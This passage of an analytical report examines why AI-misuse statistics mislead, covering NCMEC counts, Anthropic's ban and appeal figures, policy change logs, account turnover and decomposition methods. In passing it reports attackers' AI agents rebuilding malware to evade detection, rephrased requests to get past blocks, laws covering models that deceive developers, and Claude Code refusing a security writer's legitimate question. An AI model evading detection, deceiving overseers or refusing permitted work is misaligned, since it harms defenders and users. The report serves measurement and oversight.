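The national figures contain a much larger distortion. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. These came from scans of images and videos that Amazon had collected from the public web to train its models, not from anyone's use of AI.

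Few of them concerned abuse material. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of its 1,098,047 reports and retracted the other 99.60% as false positives. The scan's specificity was still excellent. Amazon had checked billions of items, and even if that means only two billion, it wrongly flagged about one in 1,800, which is a specificity above 99.9%. Real cases were so rare that false positives still far outnumbered them, as the formula predicts.

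Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces a months-long misunderstanding of NCMEC's figures to a checkbox labeled "Generative AI" on its reporting form. Companies ticked it for images that AI had made, for users' attempts to make them, and for known images found in training data. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, and told Bloomberg the following January that none involved AI-generated material. The company had set a loose threshold for matches to avoid missing anything.

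A fair comparison should remove Amazon from both years. Without its 1.1 million reports, the total for 2025 is about 400,000. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If none of them had the box ticked, the 2024 total doesn't change and the increase is sixfold. If all of them did, the other companies and the public sent about 36,000 that year, and the increase is 11-fold. The corrected increase is therefore smaller than the original 22-fold, but still very large.

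Its makeup is less clear. NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material, and says that over 133,000 others had too little information to show how AI was used. Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated material, which seems too strong given NCMEC's later breakdown. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that searches for such images itself, also found more of them in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

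How files are labeled can affect a count as much as how many are found. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the files had labeled just over 11,000 that way. If NCMEC had published a count based on the companies' labels one year and on its own the next, it could have reported a 14-fold rise from the same files.

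### Sampling all traffic

The most thorough remedy is for a company to take a random sample of everything on its service, whether or not the detector flagged it, and have reviewers judge it by a fixed standard. Social media companies have done this for years. Facebook samples views of posts, so a post that a million people see is a million times as likely to enter the sample as one that a single person sees. Facebook (2019) compares this to testing air for pollution. The sample includes violations that nobody detected or reported, and those that Facebook's reviewers wrongly let through. YouTube's "violative view rate", as Google's *Transparency Report* describes it, works similarly, and Google has paid for an outside review of the sampling.

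The difficulty is that the sample must be large. If the prevalence of misuse is 0.1%, a company that wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 0.16% would have to review about 57,000 randomly chosen accounts in each half-year. At half an hour per account, that would require about 28 full-time reviewers.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest made prevalence cheaper to measure. The company's system picks risky-looking posts more often than others and corrects for this in the estimate, so a post that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. If the model that assigns the risk scores changes, the estimate may become noisier but should not shift. A language model labels the posts using a prompt that experts have reviewed, and people check a random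 sample of its labels. This reduced the cost per label by about 95% and let Pinterest measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly. The results correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that reports would have been a poor substitute.

An AI company could copy much of this, but its task is harder. Reviewers can judge a post by looking at it, but the purpose of a coding session may become clear only over weeks of activity, if at all. Sampling would also mean examining the private conversations of thousands of innocent customers. If a language model does the reviewing, the share of misuse it catches is again unknown, although a constant error distorts a trend less than a changing one.

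For that reason, the standard has to stay the same. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on gambling content slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025. Companies have good reasons to update their standards, so they would need to keep using an old one just for measurement. Even then, the old standard would become less useful as attackers found new disguises it didn't cover.

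### Test cases, old data and parallel runs

Planting test cases takes much less work and can also reveal whether sensitivity has changed. Staff pose as malicious users, and the company counts how many its systems catch. With 500 test cases in each half-year, it could measure a rise in sensitivity from 40% to 70% to within about six percentage points. According to Briefly's *Anthropic scanning Claude chats for DIY nuke queries*, Anthropic's classifier for questions about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of the dangerous questions in a synthetic test, with no false positives. Invented cases may be easier to catch than real ones, but repeating the same tests would still show whether the detector had improved at catching those cases, provided that nobody had used them to train it.

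A company can also apply its current detector to old data. Anthropic could use one version of its classifiers to score the 832 accounts across both halves of the year, which would take little work because it has already collected the evidence. This would remove any change in scoring, but it would not find riskier users whom Anthropic missed in the first half. To find them, Anthropic would have to run its newer detectors over all the traffic from that period, which it can do only if it kept the data and has permission to search it. If Anthropic trained the new detector on cases from the first half, the detector will also recognize those cases especially well and make that period look worse than a fair test would.

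In a parallel run, a company operates the old and new detectors on the same traffic for a period. Suppose the old one flags 100 malicious accounts in that period and the new one flags 160. A later count of 200 from the new detector is then equivalent to 125 from the old one, so the real increase is 25%, although the reported count has doubled from 100. To correct the share of riskier accounts, the company needs separate conversion factors for those accounts and the rest. Similarly, when Pinterest updates its risk scores, it checks that the old and new versions give the same prevalence within the margin of error. A parallel run requires the company to operate two systems at once, and the conversion becomes less reliable as the mix of misuse changes after the overlap.

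Government statisticians have used the method for much longer. When the US Bureau of Justice Statistics redesigned its national survey of crime victims in 1992, it interviewed part of the sample with the old questionnaire and part with the new one, which did more to help people remember incidents. People given the new questionnaire reported considerably more assaults and rapes. Because both groups were describing the same country over the same period, a rise in crime could not explain the difference.

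American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes, ICD-10, in October 2015, mostly without a period of using both the old and new codes. The number of hospital stays they recorded as opioid-related jumped at the switch, during a real opioid epidemic. With no overlap to compare, researchers had to judge from the trend before and after the switch how much of the jump was due to the new codes.

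## Changes in rules, enforcement and reporting periods

A company's misuse figures can also change when it forbids something new, enforces an old rule more strictly or reports on different months, even if its detectors stay the same. Anthropic's total of banned accounts probably reflects several such changes. It rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and Anthropic gives no reason in its Transparency Hub.

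### From 690,000 bans to 11.4 million

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

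For the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, Anthropic named only violations of its Usage Policy as grounds for a ban. With its next figure, published in January 2026, it added violations of its consumer and commercial terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people can use Claude.

These wider grounds appeared one period before the jump to 11.4 million. They may explain some of the doubling in late 2025, if Anthropic had previously not made such bans or had left them out of its total. It may also have counted them all along and only then corrected the description. But Anthropic described the grounds in the same words for early 2026, so that period's jump needs another explanation, such as stricter enforcement of the same rules.

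Bans rose partly because Claude became much more popular. At the sign-up rate reported for March 2026 in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude is adding over a million new users every day*, Claude would gain about 180 million accounts in half a year, and 11.4 million bans would be 6% of them. There is no matching figure for 2025, but revenue allows a rough comparison. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) summarizes a filing for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing and gives revenue of $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. The filing's figures for 2026 imply $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $16.3 billion in the first half. If revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was between $1.4 billion and $4.7 billion, half-yearly revenue grew between 2.7 and 5.9 times, while bans grew 7.9 times. Bans therefore seem to have grown faster than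 the business, though revenue is a crude guide to the number of accounts because many users pay nothing.

The same filing comes closest to explaining the rest. Anthropic told investors that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that tighter enforcement could slow its growth. That share of revenue is $1.7–2.3 billion, most of which probably came from businesses breaking commercial terms, since few hackers or scammers spend that much. The warning was about future enforcement, so it is only indirect evidence of what happened earlier in the year.

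Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026, according to da Costa's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists reasons for a ban after verification, including being under 18 and having created the account in an unsupported location. People who open accounts in bulk to replace banned ones can also add thousands of bans without adding any new users.

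The total number of bans is therefore of little use for testing the rise from 33% to 56%. That study covers 832 accounts, fewer than one for every 1,700 that Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 alone, so the other bans could change greatly without affecting the accounts studied.

### What the appeals suggest

Appeals give a rough idea of how carefully a company bans people. Fewer than one in 20 appeals succeeded in each of the first three half-years, but more than one in ten did in the fourth. Successful appeals rose 25-fold while bans rose eightfold.

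The count of malicious accounts could rise with no increase in misuse if Anthropic began banning people on weaker evidence. It would then ban more innocent users, but also more guilty ones who would previously have escaped.

If appealing had become easier, a larger proportion of banned users should have appealed, but the proportion hardly changed (3.6 appeals per 100 bans, then 3.5). Reviewers may instead have become more lenient or better at spotting mistakes.

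The mix of bans may also have changed. An adult mistakenly banned as a child can prove their age with a passport, but a security tester mistakenly banned as a criminal has no proof that simple. Suppose that 3% of appeals against misuse bans succeed and 30% of appeals against age bans do. If age bans make up 1% of appeals, the overall success rate is 3.3%. If they make up 28%, it is 10.6%, even though neither type of ban has become less accurate. These inputs are invented, but the resulting overall rates match those Anthropic reported for its last two half-years.

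The appeals limit how much of the jump wrongful bans can explain. The 42,000 successful appeals are 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrongful as often as appeals succeeded, about 1.2 million bans would be wrongful. Removing them would leave 10.2 million, still seven times the total for the previous half-year after the same adjustment. Innocent people are probably more likely than guilty ones to appeal, which would make the true number of wrongful bans smaller. It could be larger if many innocent people give up on appealing. Anthropic requires them to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and some may find it quicker to open a new account.

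The appeal success rates are also slightly inexact, because someone banned in December may not win an appeal until January, which falls in the next reporting period. Even a perfect appeals process would show only whether Anthropic had applied its rules correctly. It would not distinguish a ransomware gang from a 15-year-old doing homework, because it would uphold both bans.

### Building a log of changes

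A reader can find out which rules changed during the 832-account study by compiling a dated log from public sources. Anthropic's announcements cover most policy revisions, and independent archives help fill the gaps. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded a privacy change for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker, has captured five versions of Anthropic's usage policy, the latest dated November 12, 2026. Anyone comparing the two halves of 2026 will need to check what that version changed. Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists the release dates of Anthropic's Opus models.

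Help pages are harder to track because companies overwrite them. In mid-2026, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an article in Anthropic's help center, set out a single level of access for security professionals. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which set out three levels, had replaced it at the same address. Someone who had not saved the earlier article could easily assume that the new rules had always applied.

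The log should list the products each change covered and the date it took effect, which may be weeks after the announcement. Analysts should also write down, before looking at the misuse figures, their guess about whether each change raised or lowered them. If they wait until afterward, a log with enough entries makes it easy to find an explanation for any movement.

| Date | Change | Possible effect on the counts |
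|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4 and makes Claude Code generally available | More misuse of coding agents; higher risk scores |
| August 5, 2025 | Opus 4.1 | Slightly higher risk scores |
| September 4, 2025 | Anthropic bars companies controlled from unsupported regions | More bans in total; some dangerous users leave early |
| September 15, 2025 | Revised Usage Policy takes effect | More bans classed as cyber; fewer for political content |
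| September 25, 2025 | Planned start of new privacy terms | More data for improving detectors and locating users |
| Autumn 2025 | Better cyber classifiers | More accounts caught, especially riskier ones |
| November 24, 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Higher risk scores |
| February 5, 2026 | Opus 4.6, with six new cyber probes | More accounts caught |
| *After the study:* April 16, 2026 | Opus 4.7 blocks some cyber requests | Fewer completed attacks; lower risk scores |
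| *After the study:* April 2026 | Identity checks begin | More bans for age and location; fewer repeat accounts |

Three of these changes fall in September 2025, around the midpoint of the study, and the better classifiers followed that autumn. Splitting the year in half therefore compares accounts that Anthropic banned mostly under old rules with accounts banned mostly under new ones. Monthly figures would be more informative. If the share of riskier accounts jumped in September, the rule changes would be the most likely cause, whereas a steady rise from March onward would be hard to attribute to them. Estimating the size of such a jump requires many more than two data points.

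The new Usage Policy is the change most likely to have affected which accounts entered the study. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a section listing forbidden ways of compromising computers, networks and infrastructure. Anthropic was already banning people for writing malware, so the section may have prohibited little that was new. But Guru and colleagues studied accounts banned under the cyber-related parts of the policy, which the new section expanded. Analysts might now classify a break-in as cyber misuse when they would previously have classified it as fraud. Because the section covers attacks on networks, which tend to get high scores, this relabeling would probably raise the share of riskier accounts.

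The same revision loosened other rules. Anthropic had banned all lobbying and campaign content, but now prohibited only deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. It also limited its special requirements for legal, financial and employment advice to products that consumers use directly. The revision could therefore raise the count for hacking and lower the count for political content, and neither change would be visible in the total.

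Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred companies more than 50% owned by firms based in places such as China, wherever they operate. Most of the companies affected presumably wanted Claude for ordinary work, so enforcing this ownership rule should increase the total number of bans but have little effect on the 832. It might also remove a few state-linked hackers before they did enough to receive a high score, or push them toward stolen accounts and open-weight models.

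New models are a special case because they can change both the measurement and the misuse. The risk score includes points for the model's capability, so someone who made the same requests in August and in December could score higher in December, after Opus 4.5 came out. But the newer model may also have given an unskilled user much better help, in which case the higher score would reflect real diffusion. No one can separate these effects from a log alone, but Anthropic could do so by recalculating the scores without the points for the model.

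### Blocking requests and vetting defenders

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced six probes to track different forms of cyber misuse, and said it might soon block abuse in real time. The probes monitor the model's internal activity while it writes a response (Fortune, 2026). They came near the end of the study and could have raised the number of dangerous accounts detected in its final weeks.

AppSec Santa (2026) dates request-level blocking to the release of Opus 4.7 on April 16, after the study had ended, so blocking can't have lowered the second-half figure of 56%. It will complicate any comparison with the following year. A blocked attacker may give up and drop out of the data, which would lower the count, or may rephrase the request 20 times and trigger 20 alerts, which could raise it.

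Blocking also stops legitimate requests. When a writer for AppSec Santa was investigating a worm that targets Claude Code, Claude Code refused to discuss it. If a company counts blocked requests as misuse, requests like this one will inflate its count.

Anthropic's verification program is meant to reduce the problem. Under the mid-2026 rules, Anthropic blocked work with almost no legitimate purpose, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, for everyone. It also blocked some work that defenders do, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but approved professionals could have that block lifted. Since October 2026 the program has had three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can get only Defense, and Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government.

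Vetting should reduce the number of honest testers whom Anthropic flags. If those testers had been getting lower risk scores than real attackers, removing them would raise the share of flagged accounts that are high-risk, even if attackers' behavior had not changed. The program also requires most members to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Some of these organizations previously used Claude without any data retention, so Anthropic can now see misuse it would have missed before.

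### Threat reports with uneven periods

Anthropic's publications cover different periods. The Transparency Hub uses calendar half-years, the 832-account study ran from March to March, and the company's first report under the EU's Digital Services Act covered May to December 2025. The September 2026 threat report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its introduction calls this the past eight months, although those dates span up to nine, and its chapter on cyber operations refers to the past six. Earlier threat reports came out in March, August and November 2025, so the gaps between reports were about five, three and ten months. Differences in the number of cases per report would therefore mostly reflect the time between reports.

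The periods covered by the report and the study also overlap by about four months. If the report's cases from those months include some of the 832 accounts, they partly repeat the study's evidence in more detail and do not independently confirm the rise.

OpenAI has published more regularly, with reports in February, June and October 2025 and February 2026. Each is a collection of case studies (the June 2025 report had ten), so together they don't form a consistent data series. In October 2024, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations since the start of that year. In October 2025, it said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. These totals don't show whether disruptions became more or less frequent, because both are minimums and the second counts only networks that OpenAI also reported. Subtracting one from the other gives about 20 new networks in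 the latest 12 months, compared with 20 in the nine or so months before, but this apparent slight slowdown could easily be an increase.

Adding the two companies' cases together could also count the same gang twice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so one gang could appear in both companies' reports.

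### Why cases don't give a rate

Calculating a rate requires a number of events, a consistent definition of an event, and a number of users or months to divide by. Threat reports lack all of these. Anthropic's account of people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, shows how hard it is to define an event. Anthropic gives the activity one label, GTG-50014, and considers it one overall operation, although it involved several operators with their own tools. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and another theft affected thousands of organizations. An analyst could count this activity as one case, several or thousands.

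A case report can establish that something is possible, and by when. Another case in the September 2026 report concerns a group whose methods match those of Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. If Anthropic is right about this, attackers can now automate that cycle. But the case does not show how many other groups are doing so.

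Publishing only the most notable cases also makes misuse appear to escalate. Suppose a company investigates 100 malicious users and publishes the worst ten. If their dangerousness follows a bell curve, those ten will average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. A year later the company has ten times as many customers, investigates 1,000 malicious users and again publishes the worst ten. These will average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, although the typical malicious user is no more dangerous. The worst cases are worse, and defenders should prepare for them, but this increase isn't evidence that AI has made attackers in general more capable. Anthropic also looks for novel cases, so each report will tend to describe something the last one did not.

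An absence of reported cases is weak evidence that no misuse occurred. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and attributes this partly to their safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if attackers had got past the safeguards unnoticed.

### What incident-reporting laws will change

New laws will take some of these choices away from the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

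These reports will cover far less than the companies' own. California's definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also includes the theft or loss of control of a model, if it leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Even GTG-1002, which broke into a handful of organizations, would probably not have qualified. Because loss of control can happen without a malicious user, the total will mix misuse with accidents.

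The laws will also introduce breaks in the data. When a company faces fines for failing to report, its lawyers will probably advise it to report doubtful cases, so reports may rise in early 2027 without any rise in incidents. New York's deadline falls before many investigations can finish, so some reports will turn out to be false alarms. Companies will have to report some incidents to both states, so adding the two totals would count those incidents twice. The starting date makes half-yearly figures even harder to interpret, because any effect of the New York law will begin exactly when a new half-year does.

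The numbers will probably be small, too, so headlines could truthfully say that incidents had tripled even if the risk hadn't changed. For example, California might receive one report in one year and three in the next. If the risk was the same in both years, at least three of the four incidents would fall in the second year 31% of the time.

Still, reports under a legal definition would improve on cases that companies choose for their novelty. Every developer would use the same threshold within a state, and none could lawfully leave out an embarrassing incident that met it. California is due to start publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027. The summaries would be most useful if they listed when each incident happened, when the company discovered it and how it was found. Readers could then check whether incidents had become more common or companies had only become quicker to notice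 them.

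## Turnover among the people counted

Even if Anthropic had kept the same rules, detectors and reporting periods all year, the share of riskier accounts could still have risen, because the second half of the study covers different accounts from the first. An account stops producing data once Anthropic bans it, so each of the 832 accounts belongs to only one half. Comparing the halves therefore can't show that any account changed.

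Guru and colleagues write as if the same people had changed. They report that "the cohort shifted" by about 22.6 percentage points, and that the population is drifting toward riskier activities without its members having to become more skilled. They may be right, but turnover among the people counted could produce the same figures.

A company can see a person change only if it recognizes them when they come back. OpenAI did this with Stop News, a Russian propaganda operation that it disrupted in 2024 and caught again in 2025. The operators first used ChatGPT to make an unusual number of images. When they returned, they mostly generated text, including scripts for short news videos and prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. This is good evidence that one group changed what it did, but the reason is unclear. A French government agency had noticed that the operation used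 far fewer AI images after OpenAI and Meta exposed it, so the operators may have been avoiding attention.

Returning groups are also an unusual sample, since they were persistent enough to come back. Those that change the most are the hardest to recognize, so the linked cases probably understate how much people change after a ban.

### Accounts and actors

One person or group can have many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The labs bought access from proxy services, which resell it and open a new account whenever Anthropic bans one. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Google also reports that attackers automate registration and cycle through accounts. The labs broke different rules from the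 hackers in the 832-account study, but their case shows that a count of accounts can be thousands of times larger than a count of actors.

A much smaller operation could have produced the whole rise from 33.5% to 56.1%. Suppose the first half contained 331 accounts, each belonging to a different person, and 111 of them were riskier. If the second half had the same numbers plus 170 accounts used by one gang, all at medium risk or above, the riskier share would be 281 out of 501, or 56.1%. The gang would have needed just under one new account a day. Accounts that short-lived would rarely leave enough evidence to enter the study, so a single gang is an unlikely explanation. Half a dozen gangs with about 30 accounts each would have the same effect.

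Faster enforcement can further inflate the count of accounts. An actor who works for 180 days and loses an account every 30 days will use six accounts. If the company starts catching each account after five days, the same actor will use 36. The count rises sixfold because the company catches accounts sooner, although each account will contain less evidence and may get a lower score.

Some groups also divide their work between accounts. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each seemed to be used for one task, such as converting browser extensions or setting up private networks. If investigators score such accounts one at a time, each may look less dangerous than the group is.

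One account can also represent many people, as with the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. Proxy networks mix requests from unrelated customers, some of whom may not know that they are using Claude. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic alleges that Chinese labs passed their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work.

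Companies can link accounts to actors, but doing so takes investigation. Anthropic connected the 24,000 accounts to the three labs through internet addresses, infrastructure and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff at one lab. In another lab's case, the accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Often the evidence is weaker. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that two Chinese operations had spread the same images of the Philippine president, but does not treat this as enough to connect them. Investigators who miss a link count one actor as two, so if they get better at finding links, the number of actors will appear to fall even if nobody has left.

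### Kitagawa's decomposition

Demographers have a standard way to separate changes in who is counted from changes in what those people do. One city may have a higher death rate than another because more of its residents are old, or because its residents die more often than people of the same age in the other city. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that splits the difference in rates into a part due to each cause. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that her formula is a special case of a method economists use to study pay gaps.

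To apply it to banned accounts, we first sort them into groups, such as amateurs and professionals. Let *w* be a group's share of all accounts and *r* the share of that group at medium risk or above. Multiplying *w* by *r* for each group and adding the results gives the overall share, *R*. The change between the halves is then

*R*₂ − *R*₁ = Σ (*w*₂ − *w*₁) × (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/2 + Σ (*r*₂ − *r*₁) × (*w*₁ + *w*₂)/2

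where Σ means adding up over the groups. The part before the plus sign is due to changes in the groups' sizes, and the part after it is due to changes in behavior within them.

In this invented example, professionals hold 20% of accounts in the first half and amateurs hold the rest. Of the professionals, 67.5% are at medium risk or above, compared with 25% of the amateurs. The overall share at medium risk or above is therefore 0.2 × 67.5% + 0.8 × 25%, or 33.5%. The table shows three ways that share could rise to 56.1%.

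| | Professionals' share of accounts | Professionals at medium risk or above | Amateurs at medium risk or above | Total | Rise due to group sizes | Rise due to behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 20% | 67.5% | 25% | 33.5% | – | – |
| Second half: only group sizes change | 73.2% | 67.5% | 25% | 56.1% | 22.6 points | 0 |
| Second half: only amateurs' behavior changes | 20% | 67.5% | 53.3% | 56.1% | 0 | 22.6 points |
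| Second half: mixed case | 40% | 75% | 43.5% | 56.1% | 7.4 points | 15.2 points |

In the mixed case, the professionals' share of accounts doubles from 20% to 40% and both groups become more dangerous. Averaged over the two halves, 71.25% of professionals and 34.25% of amateurs are at medium risk or above, a gap of 37 points. The 20-point rise in the professionals' share therefore adds 0.2 × 37, or 7.4 points, to the overall rate. The amateurs' rate rises by 18.5 points and they average 70% of accounts, which adds 12.95 points. The professionals' rate rises by 7.5 points and they average 30% of accounts, which adds 2.25 points.

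Using averages hides the overlap between the two causes by splitting it equally between them. Kitagawa also gave a version that keeps the overlap separate by measuring each cause from the starting point. In that version, group sizes account for 8.5 points, behavior for 16.3, and the overlap for −2.2 in the mixed case. The overlap is negative because the amateurs partly caught up with the professionals, so having more professionals made less difference than it would have at the start.

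Turnover would have to be large to explain the whole rise in this example. If the number of amateurs stayed the same and the two halves together held 832 accounts, the number of professionals would have to grow elevenfold, from 42 to 456. If the two halves instead had equal numbers of accounts, the number of amateurs would have to fall by two-thirds while the number of professionals more than tripled. Changes that large within a year seem unlikely, although fewer newcomers could produce the same rise if they were more dangerous than the professionals in the example.

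The result depends on how the analyst draws the groups. If "amateurs" includes both teenagers and experienced network administrators, and more of the administrators turn to crime, the formula will count their arrival as a change in amateurs' behavior. If a classifier starts giving everyone higher scores, that will also look like a change in behavior. As Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, however, the formula needs only each group's proportions, not individual records, so organizations can publish the inputs without exposing anyone. For two groups, Anthropic would need to publish only six percentages.

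### Skilled newcomers or more capable amateurs

Only some of these changes are capability diffusion. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that overlapped with a hacking group, probably working for Chinese intelligence, that two security companies were already tracking. The group used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and debug its malware, and OpenAI found that it had gained some efficiency but no new abilities. When a group like this opens its first account, the number of dangerous actors in the AI company's data rises even though the number in the world has not changed. The number in the world does rise if amateurs start breaking into networks that they could not have entered before.

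Guru and colleagues saw the number of both specialists and less skilled users rise, but do not say how much of the rise each group accounts for. Even a full breakdown would not show what the less skilled users could have done without Claude.

Diffusion can also make the headline figure fall. If 160 amateurs and 40 professionals have the first-half rates in the table, 67 of the 200 are at medium risk or above. If AI then enables 200 more equally dangerous amateurs to take up hacking, the number of riskier accounts rises from 67 to 117, but their share falls from 33.5% to 29%. Someone watching only the percentage would conclude that things had improved.

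### Moving between models

A malicious user who disappears from one company's data may have gone to another's. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding actors who seemed to use several AI models. OpenAI had disrupted one influence operation in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed another that turned out to be linked to the same actor. Someone who saw only Anthropic's data could have mistaken the second operation for a new threat. OpenAI later described a Russian propagandist who wrote articles with ChatGPT and asked it for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini.

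Organized users can switch models quickly. MiniMax, one of the three Chinese labs, was collecting Claude's answers when Anthropic released a new model, and it redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Switching to another company's model takes more work, but proxy services that sell access to several models make it easier.

A fall in malicious use at one provider may mean that the users moved to another. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data that distillers collect from Claude by around 90–99%, but this figure doesn't show whether the distillers gave up or started copying another company's model. Conversely, if another company tightened its safeguards in the autumn of 2025, some of its worst users may have moved to Claude and raised Anthropic's figures.

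Combined figures from all the major providers would show some of this movement, but not moves to open-weight models. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement edited reports claiming that teams in one province had tried local copies of two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm the claim and learned of it only because the user also had a ChatGPT account.

Some attackers who could switch to open-weight models still use closed ones. One reason to stay is that open-weight models lag somewhat behind the best closed models. In June 2026 OpenAI described two more Chinese influence operations that used ChatGPT, although the strategy in those earlier reports favored locally run Chinese models. OpenAI did not know why these operations used ChatGPT instead.

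Who leaves also affects the percentages. Suppose bans discourage half of the 160 amateurs in the earlier example, while all 40 professionals open new accounts. The riskier share rises from 33.5% to 39% because the less dangerous people have given up, so successful enforcement looks like escalation. If the professionals instead moved to their own hardware and the amateurs stayed, the share would fall to 25%, which would look like an improvement even though Anthropic could no longer see the most dangerous users.

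### Age, period and cohort

Even if Anthropic linked every account to a person, it could struggle to tell why risk had changed. If risk scores were one point higher for each month a person had been using Claude, the reason might be that people improve with practice. But the same pattern would appear if practice made no difference, improvements to Claude added a point a month to everyone's score, and, without those improvements, each month's new users would have scored a point lower than the previous month's. In that case, less and less capable people would be reaching the same level of risk with AI's help, which is what diffusion means.

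Demographers call this the age, period and cohort problem. Here "age" is the time since a person first used AI, "period" is the calendar date, and "cohort" is the date the person started. Each follows from the other two, since someone who started in March and is still active in December must have nine months' experience. Anthropic therefore can't separate steady trends in the three without an outside assumption, however much data it collects. Sudden changes are easier to interpret. If scores jump for both new and experienced users in the week of a model's release, the likely cause is something that happened that week rather than practice.

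Replacement accounts make this harder, because a criminal with two years' experience of Claude who opens a new account today looks like a beginner.

### What data would help

Anthropic could learn a lot by counting actors as well as accounts and reporting newcomers separately from people it has banned before. If the riskier share rose among returning actors, at least some people had changed their behavior. If it rose only among newcomers, turnover would be a better explanation. It would also help to know when each actor first used an AI model, as far as investigators can tell, and not just when they opened their latest account.

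People's skill without AI is the hardest thing to measure. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Guru and colleagues graded people's skill from AI-assisted work and found that the grades correlate only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. They conclude that the people who get the most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. That could be true, but inaccurate grades would also weaken the correlation.

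Better evidence would come from what people did before they had AI, such as older malware or posts on hacker forums, and from their first requests, before the model had taught them anything. OpenAI reports that one ChatGPT user who wanted face-swapping software told the model that they were a novice and needed simple instructions. Mistakes are informative too. The hackers whom OpenAI linked to Chinese intelligence discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's communications, but then used a single fixed key. Anthropic describes a French-speaking thief who used an automated system to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and other secrets, but left his own server's address exposed.

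## Interrupted time series: what the method needs and what it can show

Several of the changes that may have raised Anthropic's share of riskier accounts have exact dates. For example, the new Usage Policy took effect on September 15, 2025. An interrupted time series is a standard method for estimating the effect of a dated event. Researchers fit a trend to the figures from before the event, extend it past the event, and measure how far the later figures depart from it. The method could show how much a new rule or detector changed a misuse count, but it is poorly suited to measuring diffusion, which has no start date.

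### The equation

Analysts usually fit an equation known as a segmented regression:

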